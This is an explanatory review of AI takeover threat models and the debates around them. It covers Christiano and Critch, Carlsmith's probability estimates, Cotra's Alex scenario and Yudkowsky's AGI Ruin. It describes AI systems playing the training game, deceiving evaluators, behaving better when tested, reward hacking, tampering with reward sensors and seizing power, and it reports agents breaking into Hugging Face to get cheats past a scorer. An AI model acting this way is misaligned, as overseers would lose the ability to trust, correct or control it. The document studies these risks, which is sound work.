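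This story was not Christiano's main forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects. Inner alignment is also a surprisingly small problem. He placed the story at perhaps the "10-20th percentile on each of those axes", but gave no probability for the story as a whole. He thought a less competent society might well collapse much earlier, with AI systems stealing and committing fraud everywhere. The story also assumes only about three years between a "kind-of-weird world" and runaway technological change, which he thought a bit fast. He would find a much slower version significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

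The word "outer" in the title refers to the assumption that every system in the story pursues what training rewarded, which is making things look good to people, even after an investigation. Christiano considered this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story. He expected the systems to turn on people sooner if training produced some other goal.

One reader asked why no inspector system would expose the plot to earn a reward. Christiano replied that the plot would have to consist of steps that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone points out every catch. He acknowledged that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. The ending depends heavily on this assumption, because a single warning that people could understand and verify would give them a chance to act.

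Wei Dai doubted that society would hold together long enough to fail like this. He asked what would stop countries and political factions from using AI propaganda to drive everyone collectively insane. Christiano thought people's own AI systems could protect them, since it takes about as much sophistication to recognise a manipulative message as to write one. Dai then described a subtler attack, in which an AI holds a seemingly normal conversation about morality but always picks the natural-sounding remark most likely to lead the listener to a chosen conclusion. A defender can't compare these remarks with the ones the attacker rejected, because it never sees the rejected ones. Christiano expected a good defender to notice after a while that the errors kept pushing in the same direction. He also thought people could put off difficult moral questions until after the short period the story covers.

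The early failures in Christiano's story resemble what we have seen by 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get cheats past a scorer, much as his factory gets false earnings past its auditors. Investigators found out afterwards, which also fits this stage of the story. The frightening claim is that repairing such failures after the fact eventually stops working, and we can't tell from the break-in whether it will.

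### Was competition to blame, or the machines?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the production web needed no special explanation because its management assistants failed in the usual way, by not being aligned with their owners. Christiano agreed and asked how a firm run by intent-aligned AI could end up acting against its shareholders. He argued that such a firm would automate and trade as efficiently as its rivals, but its shareholders would still decide how to spend the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, the firm would work as hard to keep them breathing as to keep its factories supplied with electricity. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would have told the board where things were heading.

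Critch answered that by then the board would have told it not to. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and takes correction. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this to stay competitive. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't agree on a deal. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, not 1.

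Christiano thought Critch had described a badly misaligned system, since alignment research tries to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings involve. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if correction takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

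They also disagreed about how strong competition is. Critch expected organisations that want only to acquire more resources to outcompete those that also care about, say, children. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one group reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human welfare. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the reinvestment rate, the loss is even smaller. The group keeps this fraction of its original share:

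10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

So it loses about a third, and 5% of a vastly larger income would be plenty to keep people alive and comfortable.

Critch replied that the advantage might come from coordination. Dai had argued elsewhere that groups whose members share the same values can cooperate better than mixed groups. Critch thought the parts of each society devoted to production might therefore cooperate with one another and overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano couldn't see why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money and competition would eliminate it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but the thread ended with the two men still disagreeing.

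Carl Shulman added that a handful of leading governments could force a slowdown. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less. Shulman conceded that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less reassured, and estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to involuntary human extinction this century, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI power.

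Perhaps the best example for Critch's side came from another commenter, who changed the war story so that the AI systems mean well but are bad at military bargaining. They sincerely advise their leaders to make hair-trigger threats, the leaders agree, and an unstoppable war follows. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems too incompetent to predict the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might trust the systems because the systems do well at other tasks. This version involves a catastrophe without bad intentions, but it depends on a serious mistake about what the systems can do.

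Christiano has the better argument about the production web as Critch first wrote it. The firms' real objectives are by-products of training, and the boards can't tell whether they are being served or merely appeased, so the systems are already misaligned. Critch said in the thread that "imperfectly aligned" would be a better description, but was willing to say "misaligned". Competition still explains why anyone would use such systems. Shulman, who sided with Christiano, called competitive pressure the main reason people would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

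### What researchers should work on

The argument mattered because both authors were trying to influence where new researchers and funding went. Critch expected large technology companies to work hard on making AI do what they want, because it is profitable, and therefore thought an additional researcher worried about extinction could achieve more by studying how AI-enhanced companies and countries might bargain with and govern one another. Critch recommended several existing fields, including multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, and computational social choice, which studies ways to combine many people's preferences. Critch was not asking existing alignment researchers to switch.

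Christiano thought a few people could still make a large difference to alignment because so few were working on it. He noted that new fields are hard to expand quickly and that AI progress might leave little time. He also doubted that the profit motive would be enough to produce aligned systems, because many customers would be content with a misaligned system that passed its audits and satisfied the board. He favoured better cooperation in general, but thought work on existing human institutions would usually help more than multi-agent reinforcement learning. When a reader asked whether AI negotiators in his story could broker an international halt, he said this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the story's ending.

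Rohin Shah, who summarised both posts in the *Alignment Newsletter*, found them very similar. He thought each story depended on failures of both alignment and coordination, so solving either problem would make it much less plausible. He guessed that an additional technical researcher would do somewhat more good working on alignment, but that it mattered more which subject the person found interesting. Critch emphatically agreed with that last point, and said the aim was to change a situation in which almost everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

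### From forum story to taxonomy

Two years later Critch returned to these stories in *TASRA*, short for "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", a paper with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the author of the AI safety book *Human Compatible*. Critch and Russell (2023) note that most technical papers on such risks had focused on a single misaligned system. They try to cover every possibility with a decision tree based on accountability, using the questions given in the abstract: "whose actions lead to the risk, are the actors unified, and are they deliberate?" *TASRA* uses the production web to illustrate how industries could run out of control in a closed loop, and includes other stories about deliberate misuse.

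The forum post was meant to draw safety researchers' attention to a neglected kind of process. *TASRA* is addressed to a wider audience, and its introduction cites growing public concern about extinction and government efforts such as the risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Critch wrote in a forum announcement that the paper was partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, including a Twitter exchange between the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio. Critch warned readers there that many of the ideas would not be new to them, but hoped the paper would persuade others that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

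Classifying risks by who acted also lets a reader place the production web under harm from many uncoordinated actors without settling the dispute with Christiano over whether each firm's AI was misaligned. That dispute still matters to anyone choosing between the two research programmes.

Critch and Russell released the paper on arXiv, where researchers share papers without journal review, which made it easier for other academics to find and cite. A search of the academic literature would probably have missed the 2021 post. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review that combines many existing lists of AI risks, includes the paper among the documents found in its systematic search. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also cites it.

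## Threat models argued from stated premises: Carlsmith, Cotra and DeepMind's comparison

Critch and Christiano never settled how likely their stories were, partly because neither had put a probability on each step. Joe Carlsmith assigned such probabilities for a more general argument. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, on a team that wrote down the beliefs behind the funder's work on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith recalls that the team wanted a thoughtful outsider to be able to follow the reasoning without trusting its staff, and either accept it or show where it went wrong.

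### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining or keeping power over people would affect those plans.

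Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
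| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was particularly unsure how hard alignment would be. He expected it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need a system that behaves in the situations it will actually meet, and they can monitor it and limit what it can do. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. A system could hide its faults, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour and didn't know how common it would be.

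A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so failures on that scale would still fall far short of ending human control. Carlsmith thought that governments and companies might respond with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. But he also thought that a world that had let things get that bad would be in serious trouble, and he put the chance that it would end in disempowerment at 40%.

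Because the total is a product, doubling any one figure doubles the total. If alignment difficulty is 80% instead of 40%, the total rises from 5.1% to 10.3%. Raising the last premise from 95% to 100% adds less than half a percentage point. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for all the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

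In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The premises about timelines and incentives certainly look more likely to be true in 2026, when companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If we set both to 100% and leave the other four unchanged, the total is 9.9%. In 2025, as he left to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. This estimate is broader than the 2021 figure, since it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises.

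### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought the true figure was far higher. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, partly blamed the method. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability somewhere near a half. With n steps, the total then drifts towards

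(1/2)^n

which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The number of steps therefore affects the answer, whatever the truth about AI. Soares added that the later probabilities should often be very high, because whatever made the early steps come true is probably still at work. He tested himself as well. His quick guesses for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to about 69%, while a version with three premises gave 77%.

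Carlsmith had tried to guard against this in an appendix, where he cut the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original answer. This is a weak check, though, because he acknowledged that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Soares wanted Carlsmith to break down survival in the same way as catastrophe. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Moderate-sounding estimates therefore produce a very pessimistic forecast when the conditions are for survival rather than catastrophe.

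Carlsmith replied that some arguments do depend on many things going wrong. Multiplying probabilities is reasonable, for example, when the claim is that lightning will strike you while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought that AI arriving, alignment being hard and people failing to cope were also separate claims. Soares's version works only if survival requires all three of its conditions, but people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

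Carlsmith is right that no general rule can set the number of steps. Soares is right about correlation, and Carlsmith conceded part of this. He was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where everything else goes wrong. But raising that figure from 40% to 60% brings the total only to 7.7%. Most of the gap between them comes from their beliefs about AI. On the three-premise version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%.

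One of these disagreements was about warning shots. Soares doubted there would be many, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably soon be able to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any warnings it got, citing COVID-19, which had cost trillions without leading to a worldwide stop to risky virus research. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had changed policy. He expected an AI attack that killed 50 million people to cause an extreme backlash.

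### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders for reviews, and Carlsmith posted twelve of them, including Soares's, with some replies. A questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities, on the grounds that even these are better than words like "plausible". The reviewers included philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers. Two reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. The table gives the reviewers' probabilities for three of the premises and for the whole argument.

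| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | none given | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
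| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | over 77% |

(Soares answered the shorter version, so his last two premises are somewhat broader than the others'.)

Half the reviewers gave 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more. Separate premises show when two people reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but thought that if people built them and alignment was hard, very damaging failures were 95% likely. The engineer was nearly sure that people would build the systems and expected alignment to be hard, but gave such failures only a 10% chance, because warnings would lead people to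 correct the problem first. A debate about timelines could therefore change Wallace's total a great deal but would hardly affect the engineer's.

Several reviewers disputed how Carlsmith framed the problem. Lifland compared the future to a board game in which humanity is safe only once it reaches a winning position, where no company or country is likely to release a dangerous system. Lifland thought that asking how one group of systems might cause a catastrophe made it easy to forget how many developers have to behave well. Levinstein wanted more on AI systems that people voluntarily give power to, and on aligned systems that could help fight misaligned ones. Aschenbrenner thought that even systems nobody managed to correct would probably have values only slightly different from ours, and perhaps better ones.

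When Carlsmith posted the reviews, one reader was surprised that so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers. Shah, who works in the field, wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he had filled in his own figures without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for a second round, with 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's on timelines (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%), but much lower on high-impact failures (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%). Their median for the whole argument was 1%, although the six medians multiply to only 0.2%. The two figures can differ because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view,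 because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on such distant questions was unproven.

Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, about one in five million, and wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad identifies two gaps in the usual argument, which starts from the fact that power helps with almost any goal. First, an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Second, most agents that want some power don't want enough to rule the world.

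For the same reasons, a small flaw in a system's goals does not prove that the system is dangerous. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad notes that the standard examples of goal misgeneralisation come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

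Carlsmith's report doesn't fully close the two gaps. The GPT-4o test is much weaker evidence, because it shows that a model can say what people would want, but a system could know this and still act on some other goal. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long as the original for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad was one of the collection's editors, even though his estimate is far from Carlsmith's.

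### Cotra's Alex

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to explain how training could produce a system that can recognize what people want but isn't motivated to do it. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) starts from the most straightforward way to build AI powerful enough to transform science and technology, which Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. A company trains one large neural network on many difficult tasks at once, such as writing software and novels, playing games, and forecasting, while people rate the results.

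The essay makes three assumptions:

- Racing forward: AI companies try to train powerful models as quickly as they can.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far: this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science and technology, and that goes on improving.
- Naive safety effort: the companies aren't especially worried about a takeover and take only basic, obvious precautions.

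One company then trains a single model called Alex. *Threat Model Literature Review* divides what happens into five steps:

1. Evaluators train Alex to be competent and to behave safely, as far as they can tell.
2. Alex becomes a creative planner that can pursue open-ended goals over long periods.
3. Alex develops situational awareness.
4. While people are in control, Alex behaves well because this earns a better score.
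5. When their control slips, Alex has reason to seize power.

A model can score higher in training by seeking its evaluators' approval than by doing what they really want. Suppose evaluators rate 1,000 pieces of work and get 20 of them wrong, perhaps because a hidden mistake looks like a success. A model that always does what they really want scores 980, while a model that works out what they will approve of and produces that scores 1,000. Training favours the second model, even though both do the same thing in 980 cases. Cotra calls the second model's behaviour "playing the training game".

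In the essay, the company then runs many copies of Alex to automate research, and people can no longer follow much of the work. Alex may want high scores for their own sake, or training may have left it with a very different goal. In either case, taking control would let Alex decide permanently how to use its time and resources. People would try to regain control, so Alex would have a reason to defend itself or even kill them.

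This partly answers Thorstad, because Alex understands its instructions and training would reward its flaw. But Cotra still has to assume that Alex doesn't also care enough about people to leave them in charge. Thorstad could accept all the scoring arguments and still ask why a model trained on so much human approval wouldn't care that much.

Cotra doubts that the simplest fixes would help, because rating Alex more carefully, giving it more varied tasks and requiring it to explain itself would all leave it with the same reason to please its evaluators. She is more hopeful about neglected approaches, such as having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, rating how a model does its work instead of what it produces, and inspecting its inner workings for signs of its motives. She therefore concludes only that takeover is likely if companies do little more than what is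 already profitable.

### Cotra's steps in recent experiments

Researchers have since observed parts of this story, of which situational awareness is the best established. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and telling the two apart perfectly scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

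There is also evidence that models behave better when they think somebody is testing them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules secretly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the experiments showed that this belief made them break fewer rules. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Behaving better during tests resembles Alex's good behaviour under supervision, though it doesn't show that the models planned to act differently later.

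MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), studied what happens after a model learns to earn high scores dishonestly. They let a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training. It went on to fake good intentions, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, although nobody had trained it to do these things. The researchers had first told the model about ways to cheat, which makes the result less natural than Cotra's story. A simple countermeasure was to present cheating as acceptable during training. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely went away.

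The agents in the Hugging Face break-in also resembled Alex, since they worked hard for a better score by developing what Cotra and the other investigators called a "universal cheat". But nobody has shown a model that acquired a lasting goal in ordinary training, hid it from its developers and took control when it got the chance. The work described here also suggests that the assumption of naive safety effort is too pessimistic, since companies now study deception and train models against it. Still, Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe.

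### DeepMind's comparison

On 1 November 2022, DeepMind's safety team published two posts comparing these essays. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises each essay and its strengths and weaknesses, and *Clarifying AI X-risk* classifies the essays by the technical cause of the failure and the path from that cause to catastrophe.

The technical cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both. The team distinguishes them by the feedback given in training, which is good if it rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would have done. If some of the feedback is bad, the failure counts as specification gaming. Goal misgeneralisation happens outside the training data. The team admits that, awkwardly, a single bad rating among millions makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that rating made no difference.

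The path to catastrophe is either misaligned power-seeking or an interaction between many systems. Nearly every realistic story involves more than one AI, so the team uses the second label only when the harm comes from complicated interactions between systems that people rely on and can't easily stop.

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
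| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano's Part II, Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of many systems | Critch, Christiano's Part I | none found | none found |

Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced AI rewarded through a sensor will work out that its reward depends on the sensor's reading, and tamper with the sensor. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Evan Hubinger compares possible outcomes of training to three Christians. One shares God's values, one obeys the Bible out of devotion to it, and one behaves well only to avoid hell. All three may act alike, but Hubinger argues that training is most likely to produce the third kind, which is deceptively aligned.

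The team judged the essays by how well they would help researchers choose projects, a narrower test than whether they are right. Carlsmith's report has no development model, which was a serious weakness by this standard. It says little about how engineers would develop an APS system and largely ignores recent machine learning, so it suggests few concrete experiments. The team also thought Carlsmith gave too little argument for the claim that such systems would seek power by default. It praised the six premises for showing where people disagree, but shared Soares's worry that they bias the overall probability downwards.

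Cotra does have a development model, and the team praised its clear assumptions and detailed account of how deception arises. But they wondered whether human feedback on diverse tasks was an unnecessary detail, since any training that produced a competent planner might lead to the same danger. Shah's own model, the simple program search described earlier, has the opposite problem. It covers almost any kind of training, so it is hard to judge how likely the danger is with the methods companies use. A threat model can't fully achieve both breadth and detail. A detailed development model tells researchers what to test, but it also goes out of date sooner.

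The team then looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. They assumed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how it had most likely happened, leaving open how probable the catastrophe was. In their answer, developers use human feedback to fine-tune a large neural network like those behind today's chatbots, and few further breakthroughs are needed. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, with the second contributing slightly more, produce a system that plans in pursuit of an unintended goal and seeks power to achieve it. Developers don't notice because the system deceives them and they can't interpret its inner workings well enough. Important people fail to understand the warning signs. The team considered Cotra's essay the closest existing match, and concluded that alignment researchers agree more about the sources of risk than their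 arguments suggest.

A later note under *Clarifying AI X-risk* endorses the classification but reports trouble placing Soares's newer essay *Deep Deceptiveness*, which argues that honesty is hard to separate from general ability. The essay could count as specification gaming if no feedback can reliably distinguish honest from dishonest behaviour, or as goal misgeneralisation if honesty is too confused a concept for a system to carry over into new situations. The note's author was still unsure whether language models would develop the persistent goals that deceptive alignment requires.

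The lower row of the table has a bigger problem. The team knew that Christiano had imagined power-seeking systems in Part I, but analysed a version without them because it contrasted more clearly with the other essays. By Christiano's account, Part I belongs in the upper row, which leaves only Critch's production web in the lower one. The team also recorded the main objection to Critch's story, which is that it stops being an existential risk if each company's AI is aligned with its owners.

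An earlier survey found less agreement among researchers. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligence, each of Christiano's two endings, war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very uncertain about their own estimates. The findings differ partly because DeepMind's team set aside war and misuse and considered only catastrophes with a mainly technical source. The team also sought a consensus only among its own members, who worked together at one company.

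## "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and the answers to it

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, posted on 5 June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that building AGI with anything like current methods is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. DeepMind's team and the 2020 survey both started by supposing that AI had caused one, and asked how. Yudkowsky's post has 43 numbered points. He had tried several times to organise them well and failed, partly because each reader wanted a different objection answered first. He published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than publish nothing.

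Yudkowsky would settle for an AGI that could carry out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting that far, and that anyone who managed it could bring the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, and expects that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work may be simple. For decades, most neural networks used an S-shaped function to set how strongly each unit responds to its input x, until researchers found that a much simpler one, max(x, 0), works far better. Yudkowsky fears that we will build the first dangerous AI with methods like the old function, and won't have decades to find better ones.

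Two weeks later Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, mostly without arguing for them. He agrees that AI systems could permanently disempower people in an abrupt coup, and that society may respond badly even if everyone recognises the risk. He also doubts anyone could build a reward we would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise. His disagreements with Yudkowsky are mostly about how much people can learn and do before AI can disempower them.

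In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on every point in Yudkowsky's list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Krakovna, 2022) sorted 29 of the points into those that drew the most agreement, those that drew the most disagreement and those that divided the team. The table counts them under the list's main headings.

| Part of the list | Points | Most agreement | Most divided | Most disagreement | Not sorted |
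|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setting | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Distributional shift | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Outer and inner alignment | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Other unworkable schemes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The state of the field | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 9 | 16 | 4 | 14 |

The team tended to agree about what a misaligned superintelligence could do, and to disagree about what people should do and how well the field was doing. Krakovna noted that people often accepted a point as stated but not its implications for risk, and thought the two should have been scored separately. The nine points of agreement therefore can't all be counted as support for Yudkowsky's conclusion.

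### One try and a deadline

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from point 3. He considers an AI dangerous once it could kill everyone if it weren't aligned. His usual example is an AI with internet access that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture builds tiny machines that spread through the air and kill everybody at once. People can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but a bad enough failure the first time they run a dangerous one would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky calls that first run the "first critical try".

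Point 4 adds a deadline. AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the big developers all held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software stopped improving worldwide. He thinks that either the deadline or having only one try would be frightening on its own, even with unlimited safe retries in the first case or unlimited time in the second.

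Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky moves from this to the different claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach us anything about alignment. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and that their tools for understanding networks don't yet meet the standards they have, so they can tell whether they are improving. But nothing forces companies to wait, because an AI product can be valuable even if nobody has solved alignment. Christiano concludes that having one try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. Two of the DeepMind respondents mostly agreed with point 3 but called it misleading for the same reason. Another said the point is true by definition if "dangerous" just means that failure causes extinction.

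Point 13 is Yudkowsky's answer to people who hope to learn from weaker systems. One problem he expects is that an AI will deliberately look more aligned than it is. If we know nothing else, we might guess that about half of the other problems appear before this one and half after. The later ones would then first appear in systems that may already be deceiving us. Researchers could try to produce them early, but they would have to foresee them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on stronger systems.

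Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. He argued that they will die if they fail to solve it, regardless of any other problems, and that solving it would let them go on to study the rest. This is reassuring only if the remaining problems appear before a system is strong enough to kill everyone, and point 14 describes one that might not. An AI can't weigh a realistic chance of overthrowing its makers until it has one, so researchers can only simulate that situation beforehand. The DeepMind team largely agreed with point 14, though some members thought the simulations would still be useful.

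### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky also argues that building weak, safe systems isn't enough. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. In his view, somebody therefore has to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He thinks a weak system can't perform a pivotal act, because any system that could would also be able to kill everyone.

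People couldn't check the plan either, according to point 30. The AI would be useful because it had worked out things about the world that we don't know, and we would need to know those things to predict what its plan would do.

Christiano considers the idea of a single, decisive "pivotal act" misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. Together these could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being decisive. A company strong enough to destroy everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, he says, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He puts the chance that ordinary policy work will restrict AI higher than Yudkowsky puts the chance that humanity will survive. He also argues that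 verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field.

The need for a pivotal act was one of the four points the DeepMind team disagreed with most. In a 2023 interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, Krakovna called it "a very risky and bad idea". She said the framing assumes there is no other way to stop someone from deploying an unaligned AGI, and she was more hopeful about cooperation, at least between Western companies.

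One commenter on Yudkowsky's post traced the dispute to takeoff speed. *What failure looks like* describes a world where no project has a vast lead and many smaller failures come first. A developer in that world needs better oversight of its current systems and never gets a short window in which to save the world. Point 30 is also somewhat weaker if takeoff is slow, because people can check many small contributions to research even if they couldn't check one superhuman plan.

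The idea was also awkward to explain to outsiders. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which a reader wrote because the original was long and disorganised, had a section on pivotal acts. A commenter who wanted the summary to suit policymakers called that section "wildly inappropriate" for a technology executive or a general, and asked the writer to delete it. The writer kept the section as a key part of the argument but removed the example of burning chips.

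### From safe training to dangerous use

Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a machine learning system is trained and those it meets later. Yudkowsky argues in point 10 that developers can't train a dangerous AI by letting it act and correcting it if it kills people, so they must train it while it is too weak to do much harm. Its alignment must then survive a large shift to conditions where it could do such harm. In point 11 he adds that developers can't rehearse the real task either, such as burning all the GPUs, because they can't run a thousand failed attempts.

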